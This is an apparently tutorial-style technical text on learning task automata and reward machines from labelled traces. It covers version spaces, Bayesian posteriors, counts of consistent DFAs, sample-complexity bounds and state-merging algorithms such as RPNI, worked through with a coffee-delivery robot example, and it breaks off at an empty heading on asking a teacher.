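# Version spaces and posterior distributions over automata consistent with observed traces

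## Traces, task automata and the several explanations that fit them

A finite automaton is an abstract machine with a fixed number of internal states. It reads a sequence of symbols one at a time, changing state as it reads, and accepts or rejects the sequence at the end. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from reward which actions to take, use automata to describe tasks whose success depends on the order of events. Often nobody has written the automaton down, so a learner has to reconstruct it from a limited number of observed episodes and their outcomes. Many automata usually fit the same episodes but differ in which unseen episodes they accept.

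Most learning algorithms return one automaton that fits the observed traces, often a smallest one. A learner can also keep many candidates, either as a set, called a version space, or as a probability distribution over them, called a posterior.

### Traces, automata and reward machines

*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) uses a small grid of offices in which a robot picks up coffee at one location and delivers it at another. This section uses only two events from that world, *c* (the robot reaches the coffee machine) and *o* (the robot reaches the office). A trace is the finite sequence of symbols that an episode produces. A robot that gets coffee and then walks to the office produces the trace *co*, and a robot that does neither produces the empty trace, written ε. In the original, the machine reads a possibly empty set of events at every step. Here, a step without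 an event adds no symbol to the trace. A sample is a finite set of traces, each labeled "accepted" or "rejected".

A deterministic finite automaton, or DFA, consists of a finite set of states *Q*, an alphabet of symbols, a start state, a set of accepting states, and a transition function δ that gives exactly one next state for each state and symbol. A DFA runs on a trace by beginning in the start state and applying δ to each symbol in turn, and it accepts the trace if it ends in an accepting state. Its language is the set of traces it accepts. Fisman, Frenkel and Zilles (2021), in *Inferring Symbolic Automata*, also write the language as a set of labelled words, in which every possible trace is paired with a 1 if the automaton accepts it and a 0 if it does not. A sample is a finite subset of this infinite set.

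An automaton accepts or rejects a whole trace, whereas a reinforcement-learning agent receives a number at every step. A reward machine is a finite-state machine that reads events and outputs a reward at each step. Any DFA becomes a reward machine if it outputs 1 on the step that first enters an accepting state and 0 on all others. A reward machine has finite memory, so it cannot express every reward. Toro Icarte and colleagues give the example of a reward that depends on how many times the agent has visited a state, with no upper limit on the count.

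Linear temporal logic on finite traces (LTLf) is a formula language for tasks of this kind. For example, the formula F(*c* ∧ X F *o*) means "at some point the robot gets coffee, and at some later step it is at the office". Every LTLf formula translates into a DFA that accepts exactly the traces on which the formula is true. Later papers credit this result to De Giacomo and Vardi's *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (2013).

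### Planning over pairs of states

The standard model of an agent's surroundings is the Markov decision process, or MDP: a set of environment states *S*, a set of actions, the probability *p*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) of landing in *s′* after action *a* in state *s*, and a reward that depends only on the latest step. Coffee delivery does not meet the last condition, because the reward for entering the office depends on where the robot went earlier. Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi (2017) point out in *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)* that a reward defined on whole histories cannot be written out as a table, because there are infinitely many histories. The usual remedy is to add just enough information about the past to the environment state, and the state of the task automaton is that information.

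So the agent plans over pairs ⟨*s*, *u*⟩, with *s* the environment state and *u* the automaton state. One step goes like this. The agent takes action *a* in *s*, and the environment moves to *s′*. A labelling function *L* returns the events of that step, and the automaton moves to δ(*u*, *L*(*s*, *a*, *s′*)). The probabilities of the combined process, called the product, are

$$p'(\langle s',u'\rangle \mid \langle s,u\rangle, a) = \begin{cases} p(s' \mid s,a) & \text{if } u' = \delta(u, L(s,a,s')) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

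The environment is the only source of randomness, and the automaton changes state deterministically in response to it. Toro Icarte and colleagues observe that a policy (a rule for choosing actions) has the same expected return in the product as in the original task, so ordinary planning and learning methods apply to the product unchanged. The robot's action at the office door can now depend on the automaton state, so that it goes in if it has coffee and turns round if it has none. The product can be larger than the environment, with up to as many pairs as the number of environment states times the number of automaton states. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) uses an office world with 108 reachable states, which a three-state automaton would turn into at most 324 pairs.

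None of this machinery checks the automaton. An agent with the wrong one will plan impeccably for the wrong task.

### Sample A

Suppose an observer has labelled four traces. The trace *co* is accepted; ε, *c* and *o* are rejected. Call this Sample A.

Here are two DFAs that fit it. Both have states 0, 1 and 2, start in 0, and accept only in 2. In both, *c* leads from 0 to 1, a further *c* in state 1 changes nothing, *o* leads from 1 to 2, and no symbol leads out of 2. They differ only in where *o* leads from state 0. In the first, the coffee automaton, *o* leads back to 0, so the robot achieves nothing by going to the office without coffee. This DFA accepts every trace in which an *o* comes somewhere after a *c*. In the second, the second-stop automaton, *o* leads from 0 to 1, as *c* does. This DFA accepts every trace with an *o* in second place or later.

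Both automata label all four traces correctly, but they disagree on *oo*. The coffee automaton is still in state 0 at the end and rejects, while the second-stop automaton has gone from 0 to 1 to 2 and accepts.

Preferring smaller machines does not decide between the two automata, because both have three states, the minimum for Sample A. No DFA with two states fits the sample. Its start state would have to reject, so its other state would have to accept. Because *c* is rejected, the symbol *c* would have to lead from the start state back to itself. Then *co* and *o* would end in the same state, but the sample gives them opposite labels. By the count in the next section, 52 other three-state automata also fit.

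If a robot plans with the second-stop automaton, and the office is nearby but the coffee machine is at the far end of the building, its best plan is to enter the office, step out and enter again. If the task actually requires coffee, this plan earns no reward, however often the robot repeats it. Sample A contains no evidence about whether coffee is part of the task, so if a programmer accepts the first automaton that a search procedure finds, the search order determines whether the robot treats coffee as required.

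### Hypothesis classes and version spaces

Keeping the candidates requires saying which ones are eligible. The hypothesis class is the set of automata or formulas that the learner considers at all, such as all DFAs with at most *n* states. A member of the class is consistent with a sample if it gives every trace in the sample its observed label. The version space is the set of all consistent members:

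$$V_H(S) = \{A \in H : A \text{ gives } w \text{ the label } y \text{ for every } (w,y) \in S\}.$$

The concept is much older than reward machines. In *Version Spaces*, Mitchell (1977) presented an algorithm that finds all rules consistent with a set of positive and negative examples and removes those that conflict with each new example. He discussed it in connection with Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules in chemical spectroscopy. Roy and Huang use the same definition for LTLf formulas.

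If the class contains DFAs of every size, no finite sample fixes the label of a trace outside the sample, because adding enough states to any consistent automaton can change its label for that trace alone. Limiting the number of states makes it possible to generalise from the data. Suppose that the class contains only DFAs with at most three states, and that the observer now labels *oo* as rejected. In every remaining candidate, *o* must then lead from state 0 back to state 0, so all of them reject *ooo* and every longer run of *o*'s, and accept *oco*. If three states are enough, this one label therefore fixes infinitely many others.

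A logical language restricts the class in a less obvious way. For example, a three-state automaton can accept once the robot reaches the office after an odd number of visits to the coffee machine. This automaton fits Sample A, but no LTLf formula describes it because LTLf cannot count modulo two. De Giacomo and Vardi give "the trace has even length" as an example of a property that LTLf cannot express. Whether excluding such automata is desirable depends on the task, and it probably is for the coffee task.

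### Bayes' rule for automata

A version space treats its members alike. To weight them, the learner needs a prior *P*(*A*), which is the probability of automaton *A* before any data, and a likelihood *P*(*S* | *A*), the probability of the observed labels if *A* is the true task. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior:

$$P(A \mid S) = \frac{P(S \mid A)\,P(A)}{\sum_{A' \in H} P(S \mid A')\,P(A')}.$$

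If the labels are noise-free, the likelihood is 1 for a consistent automaton and 0 for any other. Inconsistent automata therefore have posterior probability 0, and each consistent one has its prior probability divided by the total prior probability of the version space. If the prior is positive on the whole class, the support of the posterior (the automata with positive posterior probability) is exactly the version space. An automaton with zero prior probability is excluded from the support whatever the data, even if it is consistent.

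Noise also breaks the basic version-space approach, because a single wrong label can permanently eliminate the true automaton. Mitchell (1997) notes in lecture slides for his textbook *Machine Learning* that the approach assumes noise-free data. Hirsh (1994), in *Generalizing Version Spaces*, extended the method to inconsistent data. A posterior needs only a small change to handle noise. If each label is wrong with probability η, independently of the rest, an automaton that disagrees with *k* of *m* labels has likelihood η<sup>*k*</sup>(1 − η)<sup>*m*−*k*</sup>. With η = 0.1, one disagreement reduces a candidate's weight to a ninth of what a perfect fit would give it, but does not rule the candidate out.

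The posterior probability that an unseen trace is accepted is the sum of the posterior weights of the candidates that accept it. For Sample A and three-state DFAs, a uniform prior makes the probability that *oo* is accepted exactly one half. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (Topper, Velasquez and Atia, 2024) uses a prior that favours machines in which most events leave the state unchanged. Each transition has probability 3/5 of leading back to its own state, and the rest is spread evenly over the other states. Suppose this rule governs the transitions of the three-state DFAs and all choices of accepting states are equally likely. In state 0, the symbol *o* then leads back to state 0 with weight 3/5 or to state 1 with weight 1/5, and the probability that *oo* is accepted falls to one quarter, although the data are the same.

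Under this second prior, the coffee automaton is the MAP estimate, the candidate with the highest posterior probability, but that probability is only about 16%. A learner that reports only the MAP estimate discards candidates that together hold about 84% of the posterior probability.

### Labels, rewards and demonstrations

The likelihood depends on what the learner observes, and work on task automata uses three kinds of data. The simplest is labelled traces, where someone who knows the task, or a test of success, marks each trace as accepted or rejected. Sample A consists of labelled traces.

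Traces with observed rewards come from an agent that acts in the environment and records the reward at every step. Each episode tends to provide more information. For example, if the task gives a reward of 1 on completion, an episode with the trace *co* and the rewards 0 and then 1 provides two labels, *c* rejected and *co* accepted. A candidate reward machine is consistent if it reproduces the whole reward sequence, and the version space works as before.

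An expert's demonstrations carry neither labels nor rewards. The learner sees what the expert did and has to infer the task that would make this sensible. Topper and colleagues record, for each decision, the environment state *s*, the trace λ so far and the action *a*, and assume that the expert picks actions with probability

$$P(a \mid s, \lambda, R) = \frac{e^{\alpha Q(s,\lambda,a,R)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\alpha Q(s,\lambda,a',R)}},$$

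where *R* is the candidate reward machine, *Q* is the return from taking *a* and then acting optimally in the product of environment and machine, and α sets how close to optimal the expert is. Every action has positive probability under every candidate, so a demonstration never refutes a machine outright, and a version space has nothing to eliminate. It can only shift weight. An expert who walks past the office to a distant coffee machine makes the coffee automaton more probable, since the second-stop automaton would have allowed a shorter route. If the coffee machine stands on the way to the office, the expert's best route is the same under both, and the demonstration does little to tell them apart.

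### Different machines, same language

Different automata can also accept exactly the same traces. For example, state 2 of the coffee automaton can be split into two accepting states, each of which moves to the other on every symbol. The new DFA has four states but accepts the same traces as the original, so no labeled trace can distinguish them. As Brafman and colleagues recall, every DFA has a unique smallest equivalent, so one can test whether two DFAs are equivalent by minimizing both and checking that the results match up to the names of the states.

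The coffee automaton and the second-stop automaton have different languages, and *oo* is a distinguishing trace for them because one accepts it and the other rejects it. A learner that counts automata with different structures but the same language as separate explanations will overstate its uncertainty. A prior spread over diagrams will also favour languages that have many diagrams. Topper and colleagues remove one source of duplicates by excluding machines with states that no trace can reach. Roy and Huang discard any candidate that no trace can distinguish from the current hypothesis.

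The environment can also make a difference in language irrelevant. The two automata for Sample A disagree only on traces that begin with *oo*. If the only way out of the office led past the coffee machine, no episode could begin that way, and the choice between the two automata would not matter for this robot. Roy and Huang call such candidates equivalent relative to the environment.

If the remaining candidates disagree about a trace's label, the data have not determined it, and the learner can report the ambiguity instead of guessing. An agent that has to act can look for a plan that succeeds under all the candidates, or under the most probable ones. For example, fetching coffee and then going to the office satisfies both automata above. The learner can also choose its next episode, or its next question to a teacher, to eliminate as many candidates as possible.

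## How many automata fit a sample, and how fast labels rule them out

Sample A is small enough that we can count by hand the automata that fit it. The same reasoning, applied to larger automata, gives the size of a whole hypothesis class, which determines how many labels a learner needs.

### Counting the candidates for Sample A

The argument against two-state DFAs also rules out any three-state DFA in which *c* leads from the start state, 0, back to 0. In the remaining ones, *c* leads from 0 to a second rejecting state, 1, and *o* leads from 1 to the accepting state, 2. This fixes two of the six transitions and which states accept.

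Four transitions remain free. From state 0, *o* can lead to 0 or 1 but not to 2, because the observer rejected *o*. From state 1, *c* can lead to any of the three states, as can each of the two symbols from state 2. That makes 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 54 complete DFAs.

None of the 54 DFAs is counted twice under different state names, because state 1 is defined as the state that *c* reaches and state 2 as the state that *co* reaches. The DFAs are also all minimal. If one had two equivalent states, merging them would give a DFA with at most two states and the same language, but no DFA that small fits Sample A. Because a minimal DFA is unique up to the names of its states, the 54 DFAs have 54 different languages.

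In many tasks success is permanent. For example, nothing the robot does after delivering the coffee undoes the delivery. In such tasks, both symbols must lead from state 2 back to state 2, which leaves only 2 × 3 = 6 candidates.

| *o* leads from 0 to | *c* leads from 1 to | The automaton accepts as soon as |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | an office visit has followed a coffee (the coffee automaton) |
| 0 | 0 | an office visit has followed an odd number of coffees |
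| 0 | 2 | any event has followed a coffee |
| 1 | 1 | an office visit has come second or later (the second-stop automaton) |
| 1 | 0 | an office visit has come in an even-numbered place |
| 1 | 2 | two events of any kind have happened |

Two of the six count modulo two, so a learner that considers only LTLf formulas is left with four.

### What each label removed

Domaratzki, Kisman and Shallit computed in *On the Number of Distinct Languages Accepted by Finite Automata* that DFAs with at most three states over two symbols accept 1,054 different languages. These are the candidates before any data. A case-by-case count by hand gives the following numbers of languages that remain after each of the four labels.

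| Labels so far | Languages left | Languages left if success is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1,054 | 34 |
| ε rejected | 527 | 33 |
| and *c* rejected | 267 | 24 |
| and *o* rejected | 136 | 16 |
| and *co* accepted | 54 | 6 |

The first label halves the class exactly, because every automaton has a counterpart with accepting and rejecting states exchanged. Each of the next two labels nearly halves it again, and the last removes 60% of what remains. *Estimating Average-Case Learning Curves* calls the total prior probability of a version space its volume. With a uniform prior over the 1,054 languages, the volume falls from 1 to about 0.05.

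The right-hand column starts at 34, so assuming permanent success shrinks the class by a factor of 31 before the robot has moved, while the four labels together shrink the full class by a factor of less than 20. Haussler (1986) argued in *Quantifying the inductive bias in concept learning* that one can measure such a restriction and relate it directly to learning performance. If the robot can spill the coffee after delivering it, however, the assumption is false and all six remaining candidates are wrong.

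Since a label has two possible values, singling out one of *N* candidates takes at least log₂ *N* labels in the worst case, which is the size of the class in bits. For the 54 candidates this is 5.75, so at least six more labels are needed in the worst case. The seven labels of *oo*, *cc*, *cco*, *coc*, *coco*, *coo* and *cooo* are always enough, because they determine all four free transitions.

### The size of the class in general

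For *n* states and *k* symbols, there are 2<sup>*n*</sup> ways to choose the accepting states and *n*<sup>*kn*</sup> ways to fill in the transition table. If every state is reachable from the start state (such a DFA is called accessible), then renaming the other *n* − 1 states produces (*n* − 1)! different tables for the same machine. The number of accessible DFAs is therefore at most

$$\frac{2^n\, n^{kn}}{(n-1)!}.$$

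Domaratzki and colleagues call this bound trivial, and it is somewhat loose because many of the tables it counts have unreachable states. For *n* = 3 and *k* = 2 it gives 2,916. Almeida, Moreira and Reis (2009), in *Aspects of Enumeration and Generation with a String Automata Representation*, list the exact figures: 216 transition structures, each with 8 possible sets of accepting states, for a total of 1,728 accessible DFAs, of which 1,028 are minimal. Adding the 26 languages that need only one or two states gives the 1,054 above.

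| States (two symbols) | Upper bound | Accessible DFAs | Minimal DFAs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2,916 | 1,728 | 1,028 |
| 5 | 13,020,833 | 5,141,600 | 3,705,306 |
| 7 | 1.2 × 10<sup>11</sup> | 3.3 × 10<sup>10</sup> | 2.5 × 10<sup>10</sup> |
| 10 | 2.8 × 10<sup>17</sup> | 4.5 × 10<sup>16</sup> | not counted |

The ten-state figure for accessible DFAs is the number of transition structures, 43,631,250,229,700, multiplied by the 2<sup>10</sup> possible sets of accepting states. The first number comes from entry *A006689* in the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. The bound is about 58 bits and the exact count about 55, a difference that hardly matters when estimating how many labels a learner needs.

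Counting machines instead of languages makes little difference. Bassino, David and Sportiello (2011) proved in *Asymptotic enumeration of Minimal Automata* that the share of accessible DFAs that are minimal approaches exp(−½*c*<sub>*k*</sub>*n*<sup>2−*k*</sup>), where *n* is the number of states, *k* is the alphabet size and *c*<sub>*k*</sub> is a constant that depends on *k*. For two symbols this is about 85%, whatever the number of states, and for three or more it tends to 100% as *n* grows. Redundancy in a large random automaton nearly always comes from two states that both accept or both reject and have the same transitions. This becomes rarer as the alphabet grows.

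Listing these classes one by one becomes impractical as the number of states grows. Almeida and colleagues needed 344 hours of processor time to find the minimal automata among those with seven states. They could generate the bare transition structures much faster, about 7 × 10<sup>11</sup> nine-state structures in 12 hours on one machine. At that rate, generating the ten-state structures would take a month, not counting the time to test them against a sample.

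### How many random labels are enough

Suppose that someone draws traces independently from a fixed probability distribution and labels each one correctly. The error of a candidate is the probability that it mislabels a trace drawn in this way. A candidate whose error exceeds ε agrees with any one random label with probability below 1 − ε, and it agrees with *m* of them with probability below (1 − ε)<sup>*m*</sup>, which is at most *e*<sup>−ε*m*</sup>. There are at most |*H*| such candidates, so the probability that even one of them survives is below |*H*|*e*<sup>−ε*m*</sup>. Setting this equal to δ and solving for *m* gives the standard bound for a finite class, which MIT's *Learnability and VC Dimension* states in the same form:

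$$m \ge \frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

After that many labels, with probability at least 1 − δ, every consistent automaton in the class has error at most ε. For ten states and two symbols, ln |*H*| is about 40.2, so with ε and δ both at 5%, the bound is (40.2 + 3.0)/0.05, or about 860 labels. Lowering δ from 5% to 0.1% adds only about 80 labels, while halving ε doubles the number. With ε and δ both at 5%, the bound is 200 labels for the 1,054 languages of the three-state class and 131 for the 34 with permanent success.

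The guarantee covers the whole version space, so it is useful to a learner that keeps many candidates. Any two remaining candidates can disagree on at most 2ε of the traces, here 10%, because one of them is wrong wherever they disagree. The version space may still contain a great many languages at that point.

The figure of 860 labels is far larger than the size of the class in bits, which is about 58. If a learner could always find a trace whose label splits the remaining candidates exactly in half, about 58 labels would reduce the ten-state class to a single language. Random labels are much slower because most of them eventually match what all the remaining candidates predict, and so eliminate none. A candidate that is wrong on 5% of traces still has about a 5% chance of being in the version space after 58 random labels.

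The bound is also pessimistic. *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds* (1996) points out that analyses of this kind treat every hypothesis with error above ε as if its error were only ε. Automata with far larger errors are ruled out much sooner. For example, one that is wrong on half of all traces has about one chance in a thousand of surviving ten labels. Grouping the automata by error gives a sharper bound, but this requires knowing how many automata have each error under the given distribution.

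### The VC dimension

The Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, or VC dimension, measures the flexibility of a class as the largest number *d* for which the class can label some set of *d* traces in all 2<sup>*d*</sup> possible ways. DFAs with at most three states can label the four traces of Sample A in all 16 ways, so the dimension of this class is at least 4. It is at most 10, because labelling 11 traces in every possible way would take 2,048 different languages, more than the class contains.

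For *n*-state DFAs over an alphabet of *k* ≥ 2 symbols, the VC dimension is (*k* − 1 + *o*(1)) *n* log₂ *n*, where *o*(1) vanishes as *n* grows. *Random DFAs are Efficiently PAC Learnable* (Kontorovich, 2009) uses this result, and *VC-dimensions of nondeterministic finite automata for words of equal length* (Kjos-Hanssen, Felix and colleagues, 2020) credits work on the VC dimension of DFAs to Ishigami and Tani. *On the Average Complexity of Moore's State Minimization Algorithm* (2009) restates Korshunov's law that the number of accessible DFAs grows like αβ<sup>*n*</sup>*n*<sup>(*k*−1)*n*</sup>, with constants α and β. The base-2 logarithm of this count is (*k* − 1) *n* log₂ *n* plus a term proportional to *n*, so it has the same leading term as the VC dimension. The count in bits therefore does not greatly overstate how flexible large automata are.

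For small automata, the VC dimension gives a looser bound than the finite-class argument. Kontorovich quotes a general error bound for any consistent hypothesis, (4/*m*)(*d* log(2*em*/*d*) + log(4/δ)). With ten states and two symbols, the leading term of *d* is 33. Using that value for *d*, the bound requires more than 20,000 labels to reach 5% error, compared with 860 for the finite-class bound.

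### Where the guarantees stop

Both bounds assume that later traces come from the same distribution as the labelled ones. *Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space* notes that the learner need not know this distribution, but a reinforcement-learning agent changes it by acting. Suppose coffee is part of the task and a wandering robot produces traces beginning with *oo* 2% of the time. The second-stop automaton is then wrong on at most 2% of traces, so it can easily fit every label in a sample sized to keep error below 5%. A robot that plans with this automaton will go to the office twice in every episode, and the automaton will be wrong on all of that robot's traces. The bounds also assume that the labelled traces are independent. An episode with a reward at every step labels all the prefixes of its trace, but these prefixes share a history, so a thousand of them from ten long episodes can't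 be counted as a thousand independent draws.

The class must also contain the true task. Three-state DFAs can fit every labelling of the four traces in Sample A, so the sample could not have shown that a task needs four states. If the true task is outside the class, every automaton in the version space is wrong, though the learner might discover the problem if more data empties the version space. A learner that drops the assumption and looks for the automaton with the fewest mistakes needs more labels. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) uses a bound in which the excess error shrinks only with the square root of *m*, so halving it takes four times as many labels. For the ten-state class, Hoeffding's inequality (a standard limit on how far an average strays from its expected value) gives a figure of about 8,800 labels for bringing every automaton's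 observed error rate within five percentage points of its true rate.

Not knowing the number of states is a smaller problem. The 2020 paper assigns a weight to each size, with the weights summing to at most 1, and penalizes larger automata more. Using weight 2<sup>−*n*</sup> in the finite-class bound adds about 140 labels for an automaton of ten states.

Neither bound helps to find a consistent automaton. *Learning deterministic finite-state machines from the prefixes of a single string* (Dumitru, Yoshinaka and Shinohara, 2026) proves that finding a smallest one is NP-hard even when the sample consists of all prefixes of one binary string. Kontorovich avoids this search for the case where fair coin flips determine the target automaton's accepting states. The algorithm draws random *n*-state DFAs, keeps those that agree with the labels noticeably more or less than half the time, and combines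 them in a weighted vote that fits the whole sample. Task automata have far fewer accepting states than coin flips would produce, so the result may not carry over to them. The vote is also awkward to plan with, because an agent would have to track the state of every automaton in it. For ten states and 860 labels, Kontorovich's formulas allow for about 5,400 automata.

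## The lattice of automata made by merging states of a prefix tree

A learner can build candidate automata from the accepted traces instead of testing every automaton of a given size. It starts with a tree-shaped automaton that accepts only those traces, then generalises by merging states. Ordered from specific to general, the resulting automata form a lattice, in which any two have a least general automaton above both and a most general one below both. The rejected traces limit how far the learner can merge.

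### Merging the states of a tree

Suppose the observer of Sample A labels one more trace, *cco*, as accepted. The accepted traces are now *co* and *cco*, and the rejected ones are still ε, *c* and *o*.

The prefix tree acceptor has one state for each prefix of an accepted trace. Here the prefixes are ε, *c*, *cc*, *co* and *cco*, so the tree has five states. Each transition leads from a prefix to one that is one symbol longer, and the states *co* and *cco* accept. Unlike the DFAs counted earlier, the tree is missing some transitions. For example, the start state has no transition on *o*. The tree rejects any trace that requires a missing transition.

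A partition divides the states into blocks that do not overlap. The quotient automaton has these blocks as its states. A block accepts if at least one state in it accepts, and the transitions carry over from the original automaton:

$$B' \in \delta'(B,a) \iff q' \in \delta(q,a) \text{ for some } q \in B \text{ and } q' \in B'.$$

If the learner merges *c* with *cc*, the transition between them becomes a loop, and the robot can visit the coffee machine any number of times. The merged state also has two transitions for *o*, one to *co* and one to *cco*, so this quotient is nondeterministic. A nondeterministic automaton accepts a trace if at least one of its runs on that trace ends in an accepting state.

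Merging can only enlarge the language. If a trace takes the original automaton through the states *q*<sub>0</sub>, *q*<sub>1</sub>, …, *q*<sub>*m*</sub> to acceptance, then the blocks that contain these states form an accepting run in the quotient. So every quotient of the tree accepts *co* and *cco*, and only a rejected trace can rule one out. Once a quotient accepts a rejected trace, all further merges of it do too, so the learner can discard them untested.

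Five states have 52 partitions. Dupont and Miclet (1998) calculate in *Inférence grammaticale régulière* that 30 states have 8.5 × 10<sup>23</sup>. They find it paradoxical that more accepted traces make the tree larger and the search harder.

### Which automata the lattice contains

A set of accepted traces is structurally complete for an automaton if the traces together use every transition and end in every accepting state. Older definitions required only that they use every transition. *What is the search space of Regular Inference?* (Dupont, Miclet and Vidal, 1994) added the condition on accepting states. Without it, the single trace *co* would be structurally complete for an automaton that accepts exactly *c* and *co*, since it uses both transitions. But no quotient of the prefix tree for *co* is that automaton, because the state reached by *c* is not accepting in the tree, and merging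 it with the accepting state would create a loop.

With the extended definition, the minimal DFA of the target language is a quotient of the prefix tree whenever the accepted traces are structurally complete for it. The proof is to put two prefixes in the same block if they reach the same state of the target. The quotient then has all the target's transitions and accepting states, because the traces use all of them, and it has no others.

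A companion theorem covers nondeterministic automata. It starts from a larger automaton in which each accepted trace has its own branch and the branches share only the start state. For *co* and *cco* this automaton has six states, which can be partitioned in 203 ways. Its quotients are exactly the automata, deterministic or not, for which the accepted traces are structurally complete. The prefix tree is one of these quotients, so its lattice is part of the larger automaton's lattice.

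Dupont and Miclet also prove that a learner can reach every deterministic quotient of the tree by merging two blocks at a time without passing through a nondeterministic automaton. The proof undoes the merges by repeatedly finding the first block, in order of prefix length, that contains more than one prefix and splitting off its earliest prefix. That prefix has only one predecessor in the tree, which is still in a block of its own, so the split cannot give any state two transitions for the same symbol.

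### The 52 partitions, checked by hand

The rejected traces eliminate most of the 52 quotients. The start state cannot merge with *co* or *cco*, because the quotient would accept ε. It also cannot merge with *c* or *cc*, because *o* would then lead from the start to an accepting state, so it stays alone. The state *c* cannot merge with *co* or *cco*, because the quotient would accept the trace *c*. Seven partitions meet these conditions.

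| States merged | Traces accepted | Deterministic |
|---|---|---|
| none | *co* and *cco* | yes |
| *co* with *cco* | *co* and *cco* | yes |
| *cc* with *co* | *cc*, *co*, *cco* and *coo* | yes |
| *cc* with *cco* | *co*, and *cc* followed by any number of *o*'s | yes |
| *cc* with *co* and *cco* | *c*, then any one event, then any number of *o*'s | yes |
| *c* with *cc* | one or more *c*'s, then one *o* | no |
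| *c* with *cc*, and *co* with *cco* | one or more *c*'s, then one *o* | yes |

The seven automata have five different languages. Two of the automata allow no further merging. The first, the repeat-coffee automaton, merges *c* with *cc* and *co* with *cco*. It accepts one or more coffees followed by a single office visit (*c*<sup>+</sup>*o* as a regular expression). The second, the any-second automaton, merges *cc*, *co* and *cco*. It accepts a coffee, any one event, and then any number of office visits (*c*(*c*|*o*)*o*<sup>∗</sup>).

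RIG, an algorithm that Dupont and Miclet describe, finds these without testing all 52 quotients. It works through the lattice one merge at a time and skips every quotient that descends from an inconsistent one. On the five-state tree, it would test the ten quotients with a single merge and find four of them consistent. Only two quotients at the next level have no inconsistent ancestor, and both are consistent. All quotients at later levels descend from an inconsistent one, so 12 tests are enough.

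### The border set

The maximal consistent quotients form the border set. Merging only enlarges the language, so any quotient between the tree and a member of the border set is also consistent. The tree and the border set therefore describe all the consistent quotients without listing them. In the example, five of the seven consistent quotients lie at or below the any-second automaton and four lie at or below the repeat-coffee automaton, with two below both.

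Mitchell represented version spaces in the same way. *A Version Space Approach to Learning Context-free Grammars* (VanLehn and Ball, 1987) explains that his method stores only the most specific and the most general consistent hypotheses. A hypothesis belongs to the version space exactly when it lies between some member of the first set and some member of the second. These boundaries can also be used to classify a new trace, since all the candidates accept it if every most specific hypothesis does, and none accept it if no most general hypothesis does. In the lattice, the prefix tree is the only most specific candidate and the border set is the general boundary.

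The difference is that Mitchell orders hypotheses by what they accept, while the lattice orders automata by merging. Two automata in the lattice can therefore have the same language, as the last two rows of the table do. There is less of this redundancy at the border, since Dupont and Miclet show that every DFA in the border set is the minimal one for its language.

VanLehn and Ball tackled a harder case, finding all the context-free grammars (sets of rewriting rules that can also describe nested structures) that fit a set of examples. They wanted a tool for studying how people learn arithmetic procedures. The set of such grammars is always infinite, because one can keep adding rules that each generate one string outside the examples. No algorithm can decide in general whether one grammar generates every string that another does, so Mitchell's ordering is not computable for these grammars.

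They solved this by keeping only reduced grammars, which become inconsistent with the examples if any rule is deleted. They proved that only finitely many reduced grammars fit a finite set of examples. Their practical algorithm computes a somewhat larger finite set, ordered by a relation that a program can check. It processes small sets of examples in a few hours.

For DFAs, this restriction amounts to structural completeness if each transition and each accepting mark counts as a rule. Deleting one of them can only shrink the language, so it makes a consistent DFA inconsistent exactly when some accepted trace uses the deleted part. In both cases, the learner gets a finite set of candidates by considering only structures that some accepted example supports.

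A finite border set can still be very large. Suppose that each episode begins with one of ten orders, each with its own symbol, and that the five labelled traces of the example follow each order. The tree then has ten copies of the five-state tree and a new start state, 51 states in all. In each copy the learner can merge *cc* with *c* or with *co*, but not both, because *c* and *co* would then be in the same block and the quotient would accept a rejected trace. The choices in different copies are independent, so there are 2<sup>10</sup> combinations. Each combination extends to at least one maximal consistent quotient, and no two extend to the same one. So 50 labelled traces produce a border set with at least 1,024 members, and each additional order doubles this lower bound.

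Dupont and Miclet report that RIG's running time remained non-polynomial in experiments even with pruning. A variant called BRIG examines only a random selection of the merges at each level. It runs in polynomial time in practice but finds only part of the border set, and two runs on the same data can return different parts.

### Following one path through the lattice

Most merging algorithms return a single automaton. The best known is RPNI, which Oncina and García developed and Lang found independently. It takes the states of the tree in order of the length of their prefixes, and alphabetically within each length, and tries to merge each one with the states before it. If a merge gives a state two transitions for the same symbol, RPNI also merges the states they lead to, and repeats this until the automaton is deterministic. It keeps the merge if the resulting automaton is consistent.

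On the example, RPNI first tries to merge *c* with the start state, then *cc* with the start state, and both merges fail. It then merges *cc* with *c*, which forces *co* and *cco* to merge. No further merge is possible, so it returns the repeat-coffee automaton. The any-second automaton also has three states and fits the data equally well, but a reader can't tell this from the output. A different order of merges could have produced it, which is why randomised merging can produce several candidates.

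Following one path through the lattice is enough if the data include what Oncina and García call a characteristic sample. RPNI then returns the minimal DFA of the target, and no other DFA that fits the data is as small. The number of traces in a characteristic sample need only grow with the square of the number of target states. But without knowing the target, one can't check whether the data include such a sample.

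When labels arrive one at a time, RPNI would have to start again from the tree after each one. *Incremental Regular Inference* (Dupont, 1996) introduces RPNI2, an extension of RPNI that reuses the current automaton. If the automaton already gives the new trace the right label, RPNI2 keeps the automaton unchanged. If the automaton rejects a trace that it should accept, RPNI2 adds a branch for the missing suffix. If the automaton accepts a trace that it should reject, RPNI2 takes states out of their blocks, in the reverse of RPNI's order, until the automaton is deterministic and consistent again, and then resumes merging.

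Suppose the current solution is the repeat-coffee automaton and the observer labels *ccco* as rejected. RPNI2 has to separate *cco* from *co*. That leaves two transitions for *o* from the merged coffee state, so RPNI2 also separates *cc* from *c* and returns to the prefix tree. Merging then leads to the any-second automaton.

In the worst case RPNI2 takes as long as RPNI, because it may have to undo every merge, as it does here. Usually it starts from something smaller than the tree, and Dupont and Miclet report that the two algorithms give equivalent results in practice. But RPNI2 updates only one candidate, not the whole border set, so after *ccco* it has to reconstruct an alternative that a learner with the whole set would already have.

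### Asking a teacher

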